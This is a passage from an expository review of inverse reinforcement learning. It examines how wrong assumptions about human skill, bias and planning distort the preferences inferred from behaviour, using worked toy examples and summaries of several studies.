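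Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They counted a case as missed when a patient went home without the diagnosis and received it within ten days. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more should have missed fewer cases, so skill must have varied. According to the researchers' model, radiologists treat a missed case as about 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. This gives less skilled radiologists good reason to diagnose more often, because they are less sure which patients are healthy. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in missed cases.

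This worked because the researchers knew which undiagnosed patients turned out to be ill, as well as how the radiologists behaved, and could safely assume that radiologists prefer correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The figure of 6.7 also depends on the assumption that each radiologist chooses the best threshold given their own skill. An overconfident radiologist wouldn't do this, and the overconfidence would show up in the model as a preference.

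A study of six examiners who used ultrasound to look for cancer in a salivary gland raises the same difficulty. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* measures separately how well each examiner could tell malignant tumours from benign ones and how readily the examiner called a tumour malignant. The two examiners who were worst at telling the tumours apart were also the most inclined to call them malignant. They may have feared missing a cancer, which would be a preference, or they may merely have overestimated how common cancer was.

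*Watching one person at several levels of skill* could also help. If the father stops losing bishops as he improves, he probably never wanted to lose them. This assumes that his goals stay the same and that practice brings him closer to them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and in another, their behaviour approaches Boltzmann choices over optimal values. The paper proves that some methods of inferring the reward are guaranteed to work under these assumptions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

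The assumption can fail in chess. In the endgames where stronger players blunder more often, an observer who trusted the trend would conclude that players want to draw. Varying the time limit has similar problems. If the father loses a piece with five seconds to think but saves it with five minutes, the loss was probably an oversight, but extra time doesn't always help, as the four-in-a-row experiments showed.

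*Thinking times* are hard to interpret without calibration. A quick losing move could mean the father missed the threat or didn't care, and a long pause could mean he was calculating or deciding whether to be kind. The link between time and skill also differs between activities. Professional chess players' quick moves are better on average than their slow ones, but Chan and colleagues found that more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports.

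Evidence about how someone reached a decision can reveal more than the decision alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She calls in either case, but an observer who could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. Eye tracking in four-in-a-row provides a little of this kind of evidence, though the observer still has to assume that players must look at a square to notice it.

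*Asking people what they want* still requires an assumption. If the father says, "I didn't see it," his statement is also behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann's complete policy would already include. To use it as evidence, the observer must assume that he is honest and understands his own motives. He might be hiding his kindness from his daughter, for example. The assumption is often reasonable, and it is weaker than assuming near-optimal play, but people can be wrong about their own biases.

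### When the expert knows more than the observer

An observer can also mistake good judgment for a lack of skill. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. Standard IRL would infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time.

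Benac and colleagues' method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the experts' choices to make sense. It first finds the one reward function that best explains everyone's actions from the recorded data. It then keeps that function fixed and finds the smallest adjustments to the rewards in each case that make the remaining actions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest the experts may have seen something important that the records lack.

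In simulated navigation tasks, the size of the adjustments matched how much the researchers had hidden. The adjustments were 1.1 or 1.2 when they hid one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when they hid two. The researchers then applied the method to real records of treatment for dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. When the method used all the recorded measurements, the shared reward function accounted for 63% of the clinicians' decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. The adjustments averaged 5.6, compared with 13.7 when the method used only elapsed time.

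The better fit doesn't prove that the clinicians had extra information, because the method fits the adjustments to those same decisions. The method also assumes that the clinicians are close to optimal, so it would count a real mistake as missing information. Patient outcomes could help to distinguish mistakes from missing information, as they did with the radiologists. If patients who received an unexpected treatment did better than similar patients who received the usual one, their clinicians probably noticed something that wasn't in the records.

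## How does a wrong error model distort what is inferred from demonstrations?

Since behaviour alone can't separate skill from preference, every method of inferring preferences has to assume an error model. If that model is wrong, the method still returns an answer, often with high confidence. A game with only two moves can show how this happens.

Move A wins 1 point now but loses 5 points later. Move B wins and loses nothing. Every player wants as many points as possible, so A is really worth −4 and B is worth 0. An expert sees this. A novice looks only one step ahead, so A seems to be worth +1. Both choose according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to the values they see:

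Expert: P(A) = exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.02

Novice: P(A) = exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.73

An observer doesn't know how much the players mind losing points later. The observer gives later losses an unknown weight w, whose true value is 1, and assumes that everyone plans fully with β = 1. Move A is then worth 1 − 5w, and the best-fitting weight is

w = (1 − ln(P(A) / P(B))) / 5.

The expert's choices give the correct estimate, w = 1. The novice minds later losses as much as the expert does but doesn't foresee them, so the novice's choices give w = 0, as if later losses didn't matter to the novice. If the observer pools choices from both kinds of player, the estimate depends on the proportion of each.

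| Players observed | Share choosing A | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 2% | 1.00 |
| Nine experts for every novice | 9% | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers | 37% | 0.30 |
| Nine novices for every expert | 66% | 0.07 |
| Novices only | 73% | 0.00 |

### More data makes the wrong answer more certain

If the observer sees a novice choose A in seven games out of ten, those choices are about four billion times as probable under w = 0 as under the true value, w = 1. After 100 choices, 73 of them A, the 95% range for w extends about 0.09 either side of zero. After 10,000 choices in the same proportion, it narrows to about 0.009 either side of zero.

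The confidence comes from multiplying the probabilities of separate choices as if their errors were independent, which is still common practice. For example, the method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) is designed to track uncertainty about rewards, but it multiplies Boltzmann probabilities in the same way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and concludes that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

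An observer who already knew that w = 1 could try to estimate the novice's β instead. The novice usually picks A, but at any β above zero the Boltzmann model makes B more likely than A. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which means random choice and gives A a probability of only 50%.

An assistant that believed w = 0 would choose A in every game, taking the point and suffering the later loss. It would score −4 per game, while the novice averages about −2.9. The assistant would do worse because it would treat the games where the novice avoids A as noise, and so make the novice's mistake every time.

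### Four distortions

In the novice's case, the observer mistakes a missing skill for a preference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. Someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and moving it past a laptop at varying distances. A standard method would infer that the distance to the laptop doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β, representing how much attention the person paid to it. If the β for the laptop is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whether or not the person cares about the laptop.

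Pooling players of different skill produces an estimate that is wrong for every player. In the two-move game, a pool with equal numbers of experts and novices gives an estimated weight on later losses of w = 0.30, although every player's true weight is 1. If more novices join, the estimate falls, and the observer would wrongly conclude that players have come to care less about later losses.

A wrong β changes the scale of the inferred rewards, which is harmless as long as every reward is unknown. But the observer in the two-move game has fixed the value of an immediate point at 1, so only w can adjust. If this observer watches only experts but assumes β = 2, they infer w = 0.6. If they assume β = 0.5, they infer w = 1.8. Fixing even one reward in advance can therefore cause a wrong β to distort the inferred trade-off between rewards.

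All these estimates predict the original game perfectly, because the observer chose w to match how often players pick A. They can still fail in new situations. If a coach teaches the novice to look ahead, the novice will choose A only 2% of the time, while an observer who believes w = 0 will still expect 73%.

The pooled estimate fails in a less obvious way, which testing an assistant only in the original game wouldn't reveal. With w = 0.30, A seems to be worth −0.5, so the assistant correctly avoids it. But if a new move wins 2 points immediately and loses 5 later, the assistant would value it at about +0.5 and take it, although it is really worth −3.

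### When a known bias helps

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated many kinds of bias to see how they affect preference inference. They started from the usual equation for long-run value and altered one part of it at a time. Some simulated people chose noisily, overestimated their control over chance events, or were too optimistic or pessimistic. Others felt losses more strongly than gains or cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. Three more kinds were short-sighted, including hyperbolic discounters.

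The first experiments used small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the inference method the exact bias the person had. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias made the reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour did.

This is possible because optimal behaviour is often the same under many reward functions. In the two-move game, a perfect player always chooses B if w is above 0.2, so it makes the same choices whether w is 0.4 or 1. A fully planning player with β = 1 chooses A 27% of the time if w = 0.4 and 2% if w = 1, so how often the player makes mistakes reveals how much later losses matter.

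Chan, Critch and Dragan found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward they had. Drivers who planned only three or five steps left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The probability assigned to the true reward started at 25%. Observing the driver typically raised it to 50% for those who planned three steps ahead and 44% for those who planned five, but left it at 25% for those who planned seven.

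Knowing about a bias doesn't always make behaviour more informative. The novice in the two-move game chooses A 73% of the time whatever w is. An observer who knew how the novice planned would learn nothing about w from these choices, but would avoid falsely concluding that w = 0.

Chan, Critch and Dragan then had the method wrongly assume the Boltzmann model, with β = 10. This made its inferences much worse, and did more damage than the biases themselves. The inferences were sometimes less accurate than the method's initial beliefs, and in those cases ignoring the behaviour would have been better.

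Part of this result comes from the score, which was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. With 64 equally likely rewards, a method that learns nothing scores about 4.2, while one that gives the true reward a one-in-a-million chance scores 13.8. The score therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it doesn't measure how badly an assistant would act on them.

In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still led to much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann choices. So did assuming one kind of short-sightedness when the person had another.

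### How much a fitted β can absorb

A β of 10 treats people as very reliable, so some of the damage may have come from that setting rather than from the Boltzmann model itself. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β from data instead. They gave real or simulated participants a task with a known reward function, chose the β that best explained the participants' behaviour, and used it to infer unknown rewards.

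They tested this first on simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model in small grid worlds. They used 20 pieces of feedback to estimate β and five more to infer the reward from 1,000 possibilities. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than a default of 1 did, and its results were nearly as good as those with the true β.

They then simulated people with systematic biases. The fitted β still did better than the default when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moment. Fitting β can help in such cases because a low β gives the behaviour less weight in the inference. In the two-move game, an observer who first watched the novice play for known rewards would estimate β = 0. The observer would then draw no conclusions from the novice's later choices, and so would not infer that w = 0.

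But a single β also discounts choices that the novice makes well. Suppose the novice sometimes chooses between nothing and an immediate point with no later loss, and takes the point 73% of the time. These choices reflect what the novice wants. If the observer fits one β to these and the misleading choices together, it will still be 0 unless the informative choices are more than four times as common as the misleading ones. When β is 0, the observer learns nothing from either kind.

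Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If an expert picks A by accident, that choice has a probability of 1.8% under the true reward when β = 1. An observer who assumes β = 3 would give it a probability of about six in a million, and so would treat a single slip as strong evidence against the true reward. A lower β keeps more reward functions plausible, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

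This is sensible advice for avoiding overconfidence, but their argument that a low β is safe with perfect choosers doesn't hold in general. They claim that the true reward function then fits the choices best at any β. In the two-move game, if a player always chose B, every increase in w would make those choices more probable, so no finite w would fit best. A low β can also exaggerate preferences. The observer who assumed β = 0.5 for the experts got w = 1.8, and would turn down a move that wins 6 points now and loses 5 later. Whether overestimating or underestimating β is worse depends partly on what the assistant has to decide.

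Fitting β didn't work for every bias. With optimistic or pessimistic people, the fitted β did no better than the default. The best β varied between reward functions, so a value estimated on one task didn't carry over well to others. When these biases were extreme, no reward function made the Boltzmann model match the person's behaviour closely.

When people were extremely short-sighted, discounting each further step by a factor of 0.1, the best β was almost the same for every reward function, and the model matched their behaviour well. But it matched about equally well with many different rewards, so it couldn't identify the right one. A good fit and a stable β therefore don't show that the inferred preferences are correct.

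Even where fitting β helped, a method that knew the exact bias often did much better. This agrees with the results of Chan, Critch and Dragan. Fitting β limits the damage from a wrong error model but doesn't recover most of the information the right model would provide.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions in a grid world with slippery controls. They estimated β from four of the reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth. The fitted β worked better than the default for demonstrations. It helped even more when the robot could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison, because the robot could then choose the more reliable kind of feedback.

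The study shows that the approach can work with real mistakes, though only in a simple task with very few people. The approach also depends on people pursuing the reward function they are given. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Ghosal and colleagues as evidence that estimating β helps, but notes that researchers can't identify β without a known reward. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann choices, especially where safety is at stake.

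### Options the person never considered

The observer in the two-move game assumes that players know about both moves. If a player usually doesn't notice B and chooses A in 99 games out of 100, the same formula gives w = −0.72, as if the player enjoyed losing points later.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

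Simulated people chose routes through grids that contained lava. Each person picked the best route from a list they had considered, but the robot assumed they had chosen from a different list. Regret here is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list, so a negative number means that the wrong list happened to help.

| Routes on the robot's list | Did the person consider the best route? | Average regret |
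|---|---|---|
| Only some of those the person considered | Yes | 0.04 |
| All those the person considered, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of those the person considered, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All those the person considered, and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of those the person considered, and others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the bottom row came from a few very bad cases. In those cases, the person had chosen the best of several poor routes, but it was the worst route on the robot's list. The robot therefore inferred that the person liked long routes and lava, which was the opposite of the truth.

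The first two rows cancel out because Freedman and colleagues generated the lists at random, so the robot's list was as likely to be too short as too long. Real oversights are less balanced. In another experiment, simulated people considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided both the goal and the lava was better. The robot assumed they had seen and rejected this route, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

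Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the worst case in the table less likely. That wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the robot's list already includes everything the shopper saw, and the problem is that it also includes the packet the shopper missed. The evidence from chess and four-in-a-row suggests that such oversights are common, even when the missed move would win immediately.

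### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

A wrong error model can be hard to detect because it may predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A method that infers a love of boring work will predict 99% of the person's actions correctly. A method that infers the right goal but makes small errors about the plan could predict fewer. The difference becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person will take it and the first method will predict more boring work.

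Methods for inferring preferences can rest on wrong assumptions about what people know and can do, as well as how they plan. Someone who keeps forgetting their password may look as if they enjoy resetting it. Short records of many different people make long-term plans especially hard to recognise, because two people doing different things may have different goals or may be at different stages of the same plan.

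Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last possible day. If she planned perfectly, she would write it on the first day or not at all. After six days, a model that allowed only for Boltzmann noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the model treated her whole record as noise, and the probability returned roughly to its initial value. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

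The last day exposed the error in Alice's case, but observing more situations doesn't always help. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available. A model in which he values smoking would predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations, yet he may smoke only because he is addicted.

These arguments rest on simple examples, but more recent studies have tested similar problems in richer tasks. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tended to overlook patches of ice. They tried to explain the driver's routes with standard IRL, adjusting β, the rate of random choices, the discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice.

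Even the best-fitting combination couldn't reproduce the driver's routes. Its routes were noisier, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly visited one of the two ice patches, though the driver had visited both about equally often. A flexible reward function therefore can't always make up for a wrong account of what someone notices. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises.

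Results from real people suggest the distortion is sometimes small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 52 people crossed a simulated road and 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. Its method combines several planners that share one reward function but differ in how many steps ahead they add up rewards. The weight on each planner depends on the situation.

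| | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted by standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Actions predicted with variable planning depth | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Correlation between the two methods' rewards | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions but changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards inferred with and without this allowance were almost as similar to each other as the rewards from two training runs of the same method. A network that copied people's actions, without inferring any rewards, predicted at least as well as either method on both tasks.

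This is some reassurance for anyone who uses standard IRL on short tasks like these. But the correlation compares two estimates, and both could be wrong in the same way. It also covers only situations that the participants encountered. The planners in Kim and colleagues' method also aren't as short-sighted as the novice, because each learns a rough estimate of what will happen beyond its horizon.

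### Finding out what the demonstrations left out

Merker and colleagues tried to correct one distortion by having the robot ask about it. When people pay attention to a feature, such as the angle of the cup, it usually varies little between their demonstrations. If a feature varies a lot, they either didn't care about it or didn't attend to it. The robot looks for features that vary a lot among those likely to matter for the task, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind.

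In simulations, this recovered the true reward better than asking about random features or collecting more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people also gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot. The method works when people could have shown what they wanted but were concentrating on something else. It might not help the novice in the two-move game, who might still be unable to work out later losses after being told to consider them.

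Another approach is to learn from people whose preferences are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it could infer rewards from new behaviour without assuming an error model. The network came close to the best possible score on the simulated biases that Shah and colleagues had used.

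However, the new people must behave like those in the training examples. A network trained only on novices in the two-move game would correctly learn that their choices reveal nothing about w. If it were then applied to an expert, it would ignore the expert's choices, even though they reveal a great deal about w.

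## Does a slightly wrong error model give only a slightly wrong reward?

The observer's error model was badly wrong about the novice in the two-move game. Better error models may come much closer to real behaviour, but nobody expects a perfect one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate error model gives a mostly accurate reward function, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

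Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a limit on the damage. They measured the error in the model by its KL divergence from real behaviour. If p(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability the model predicts, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)).

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the predictions are exactly right. If someone splits their choices 60:40 and the model predicts 50:50, the divergence is 0.02 nats. For the novice, it is about 2.4 nats.

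Hong and colleagues write θ for the unknown numbers in the reward function, such as the penalty for a left turn. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred numbers θ̂ and the true ones θ*.

### A tiny change that ruins the inference

Their first theorem is discouraging. It concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. Take any error model q, any set of recorded actions and any ε above zero, however small. There is then some way of behaving, p, for which

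D(p‖q) < ε, but ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ · max ‖θ − θ′‖².

The divergence between the assumed and actual error models is this small in every situation and for every reward function. The maximum error in the inferred reward is the largest squared distance between any two reward functions the observer considers. The recorded actions are the ones the person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky sample.

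The proof supports a slightly weaker result. If the inferred value lies in the middle of a range, the true value can be at most half the range away, so the squared error can be at most a quarter of the maximum. An error that large would still make the inference nearly useless.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are worth more if θ is near 1, and low numbers are worth more if θ is near 0. The observer sees one choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is near 0, and people with that preference give a billion times the usual weight to numbers in a tiny interval around 1.

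The example is contrived. To keep the divergence below 0.01 nats, the interval must be so narrow that the person picks a number inside it only about once in 2,000 choices, and the observer happens to have recorded one of those. That choice is the most likely one only because the probability is so concentrated there. The general proof similarly adds a narrow spike at each recorded action and nowhere else. A real bias, such as steering too far left, would also affect neighbouring actions and wouldn't depend on which actions the observer had recorded. Such spikes can't occur in chess, because the most likely of a few dozen legal moves must have a probability well above one in 2,000.

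### When the reward error has a limit

The second theorem is more encouraging. Under two assumptions,

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(p‖q)].

The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations they meet, given their true reward function. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the squared reward error.

One assumption is that, if the observer knows how the person errs, a single reward function best explains the behaviour. The other is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues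 consider this natural but give a counterexample, a small grid in which moving up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the reward function whose predictions diverge least from the real behaviour. Suppose the divergence at the true reward function is D. The divergence at the best-fitting one can be lower by at most D, because a divergence can't be negative. But if the curvature is at least c, and the true reward function is at distance d from the best-fitting one, its divergence must be higher by at least c·d²/2. So c·d²/2 is at most D, which gives the formula d² ≤ 2D/c.

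To use the theorem, an observer needs to know roughly how large the divergence is. Hong and colleagues give a limit for short-sighted people, who discount later rewards more heavily than the model assumes. If the person's true discount factor is γ* and the assumed one is γ̂, then

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (maximum reward) · |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)).

With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the limit on the divergence is 2 · 4 · 1 · 0.1 / (0.1 · 0.2) = 40 nats. A model with that divergence would typically make the person's actions look about 10¹⁷ times less probable than they are. The real divergence is surely much smaller, so the limit is too loose to be informative. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats, the observer would have to know a discount factor near 0.9 to within about 0.00001.

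### Tests with simulated and real players

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than this calculation. The first used three small grids with a distant goal worth 3 points, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too often, while others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward. The observer assumed that people had neither bias and inferred the value of the goal from their behaviour. In all three grids, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

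The researchers found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the craft flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines. Others were neural networks whose training the researchers had stopped early, to represent people still learning the game. The inferred position became more accurate as the pilots' behaviour approached the near-optimal play that the observer assumed.

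To test the effect of real mistakes, the researchers had 10 people play a simplified version and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers treated the network as the true demonstrator. They started with an error model based on near-optimal play and gradually mixed in more of the network's choices. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and a small remaining error in the model never produced a terrible estimate of the reward.

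These tests were favourable in two ways. First, the unknown was always a single number, and behaviour depended heavily on it. Second, the tests improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which makes it better everywhere at once. A real advance in modelling people might correct common, harmless errors and leave the misleading ones.

### What limited skill does to the guarantee

The novice violates both of the theorem's assumptions. A player who never foresees a later loss plays the same way whatever weight they give it, so no single weight best explains their play. The logarithm of each move's probability also doesn't change with that weight, which makes c zero and 2/c infinite. Hong and colleagues set identifiability aside as a separate issue, but when people have limited skill, it is hard to separate from the effect of a wrong error model.

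The short argument above needs only the observer's model to be concave, so with unlimited data it still covers people like the novice. But the limit it gives can be very loose, even when the model is nearly right. Suppose a short cut saves a driver one minute but brings a fine that the driver minds as much as x minutes' delay. The driver follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and one point per minute, except on 1% of trips, when the driver misses the warning sign and chooses as if there were no fine. An observer whose model leaves out these oversights would infer the following:

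| True x | Divergence of the observer's model | Inferred x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.001 nats | 4.7 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.023 nats | 5.9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 0.096 nats | 5.9 minutes |

However much the driver minds the fine, the observer never infers more than about six minutes. Under the Boltzmann model, a very serious mistake is almost impossible, so a few oversights convince the observer that the mistake can't be very serious. When x is 10, the curvature c is only about 0.0001, and the formula would allow an error of 19 minutes. The oversights in four-in-a-row seem to be mistakes of this kind.

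### Which wrong models still identify the best action

An error model can be judged by whether it leads to a useful reward function, as well as by whether its divergence is small. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong models would still pass this test for an observer with unlimited data, using two definitions of useful. The weaker definition requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger definition requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when an assistant can't carry out the best policy and has to compare the others.

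| What the observer assumes | When the best policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choices | The best action is the most common one in every situation | Only β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |
| Optimal choices | Never, if the assumption is wrong | Never |

The condition for Boltzmann choices is easy to meet because it depends on which action the person takes most often. If a person takes the best of three actions 34% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time, the observer still identifies the best one, whatever process produced the mistakes. (The person must take every action at least occasionally, though Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms could do without this requirement.) But with two options, a shift from 51:49 to 49:51 is enough to reverse the inferred preference,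 although the divergence between the two distributions is only 0.0008 nats.

Chess players don't always meet this condition, since Maia-2's predictions suggest that weaker players' most common move is sometimes a mistake. The condition also requires equally good actions to be equally common, but players choose complicated winning moves less often than simple ones. This does little harm, because an assistant that favoured the simple win would still win.

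Ranking all policies correctly requires a much stronger condition. The assumed β may be wrong, but the person's actual β must be the same in every situation, so a driver who is alert in the morning and tired at night violates the condition.

Skalse and Abate also considered observers who are wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions. None of the usual error models then guarantees that the observer will get the best policies or the ranking right. At the time, they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function, but they left the question for later work.

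### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this presumption fails in the worst case. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies the same way, about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they rank policies in opposite ways. They object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used because it can put a reward function far from its own double, even though both rank policies identically, and it puts two tiny reward functions close together even when their rankings are opposite.

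The first problem is that when rewards are tiny, opposite preferences can produce almost the same behaviour. If option A is worth 0.01 more than option B, a person with β = 1 chooses A 50.25% of the time. If B is worth 0.01 more, they choose A 49.75% of the time. The two patterns differ by only 0.00005 nats. Skalse and Abate prove that every error model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this problem, including the Boltzmann model.

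This can also matter for people who care a lot about the outcome. Someone with a β of 0.01 would behave identically to someone who cares a hundredth as much and has a β of 1. The less skilled people are, the smaller the modelling error that could reverse the preferences an observer infers. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't help in general, because a reward function's size can come from parts that cancel out and never affect behaviour.

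Cancelling rewards also explain the result about discounting. Suppose a detour brings 89.5 points now and a loss of 100 points one step later, while the direct route brings nothing. With a discount factor of 0.89, the detour is worth 89.5 − 89 = 0.5 points, so the person usually takes it. An observer who assumes 0.9 will infer that the detour is worth taking at that discount factor, but with the person's real rewards it would be worth 89.5 − 90 = −0.5 points. Large enough rewards can produce such a reversal however close the two discount factors are. If no gain or loss in the example were larger than 1 point, the same difference in discounting would change the detour's value by at most 0.01 points.

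An observer's errors about the effects of actions can be just as damaging. Imagine a grid in which a person who tries to move right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for going straight and gives 2 for each diagonal. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 point under both, so the person behaves the same under either. An observer who wrongly believes that the controls always work would expect moving right to earn 1 point under the first reward function and lose 1 point under the second.

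The Lunar Lander players made a mistake of this general kind when they misjudged gravity, yet Hong and colleagues found only modest reward errors. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, because Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function, and one bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. Hong and colleagues' observer knew everything about the reward except one number, which left no room for large rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions can help. For instance, if only one step in a task carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the restriction has to be true, because an observer who rules out the person's real reward function in advance can't recover it.

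### A slightly mistaken expert in many environments

Another way to narrow down the reward function is to watch the same person in different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. It first tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one where a demonstration would reveal most about parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter in other environments. In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as simply rotating through the environments did with 100.

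The paper proves that, after the first phase, an agent using the inferred reward falls short of the best possible performance by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. This assumes an expert who follows the maximal causal entropy model. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, the guarantee becomes

shortfall ≲ (a term that shrinks with more data) + (the expert's own shortfall).

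In this case, a slightly wrong error model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Extra demonstrations never remove the second term, but the agent still does about as well as the expert.

The same result applies when an observer assumes the wrong β. The second term then grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error can do four times as much harm as a 10% error. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β does no harm, but they looked only at how the reward function ranks policies. The 2026 paper also scores how closely the agent matches the ideal amount of randomness, which depends on the scale of the rewards.

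The guarantee requires the expert to behave, in every environment, as if pursuing one reward function close to the true one. That reasonably describes someone who has slightly misunderstood the task, but not the novice, who acts as if later losses don't matter. Someone who plans only three steps ahead might act perfectly in one maze and hopelessly in another, and no single reward function close to the true one would explain both.

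The paper tested its algorithm only on simulated experts who matched the assumed model exactly. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal, because an expert who moves at random there shows that no reachable square is better than another. Real people may not move at random when nothing is at stake. In the new board games described earlier, observers expected players in lost positions to favour particular moves. An observer who picks the most informative environments could therefore pick those where the error model is least reliable.

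### When better models of people should pay

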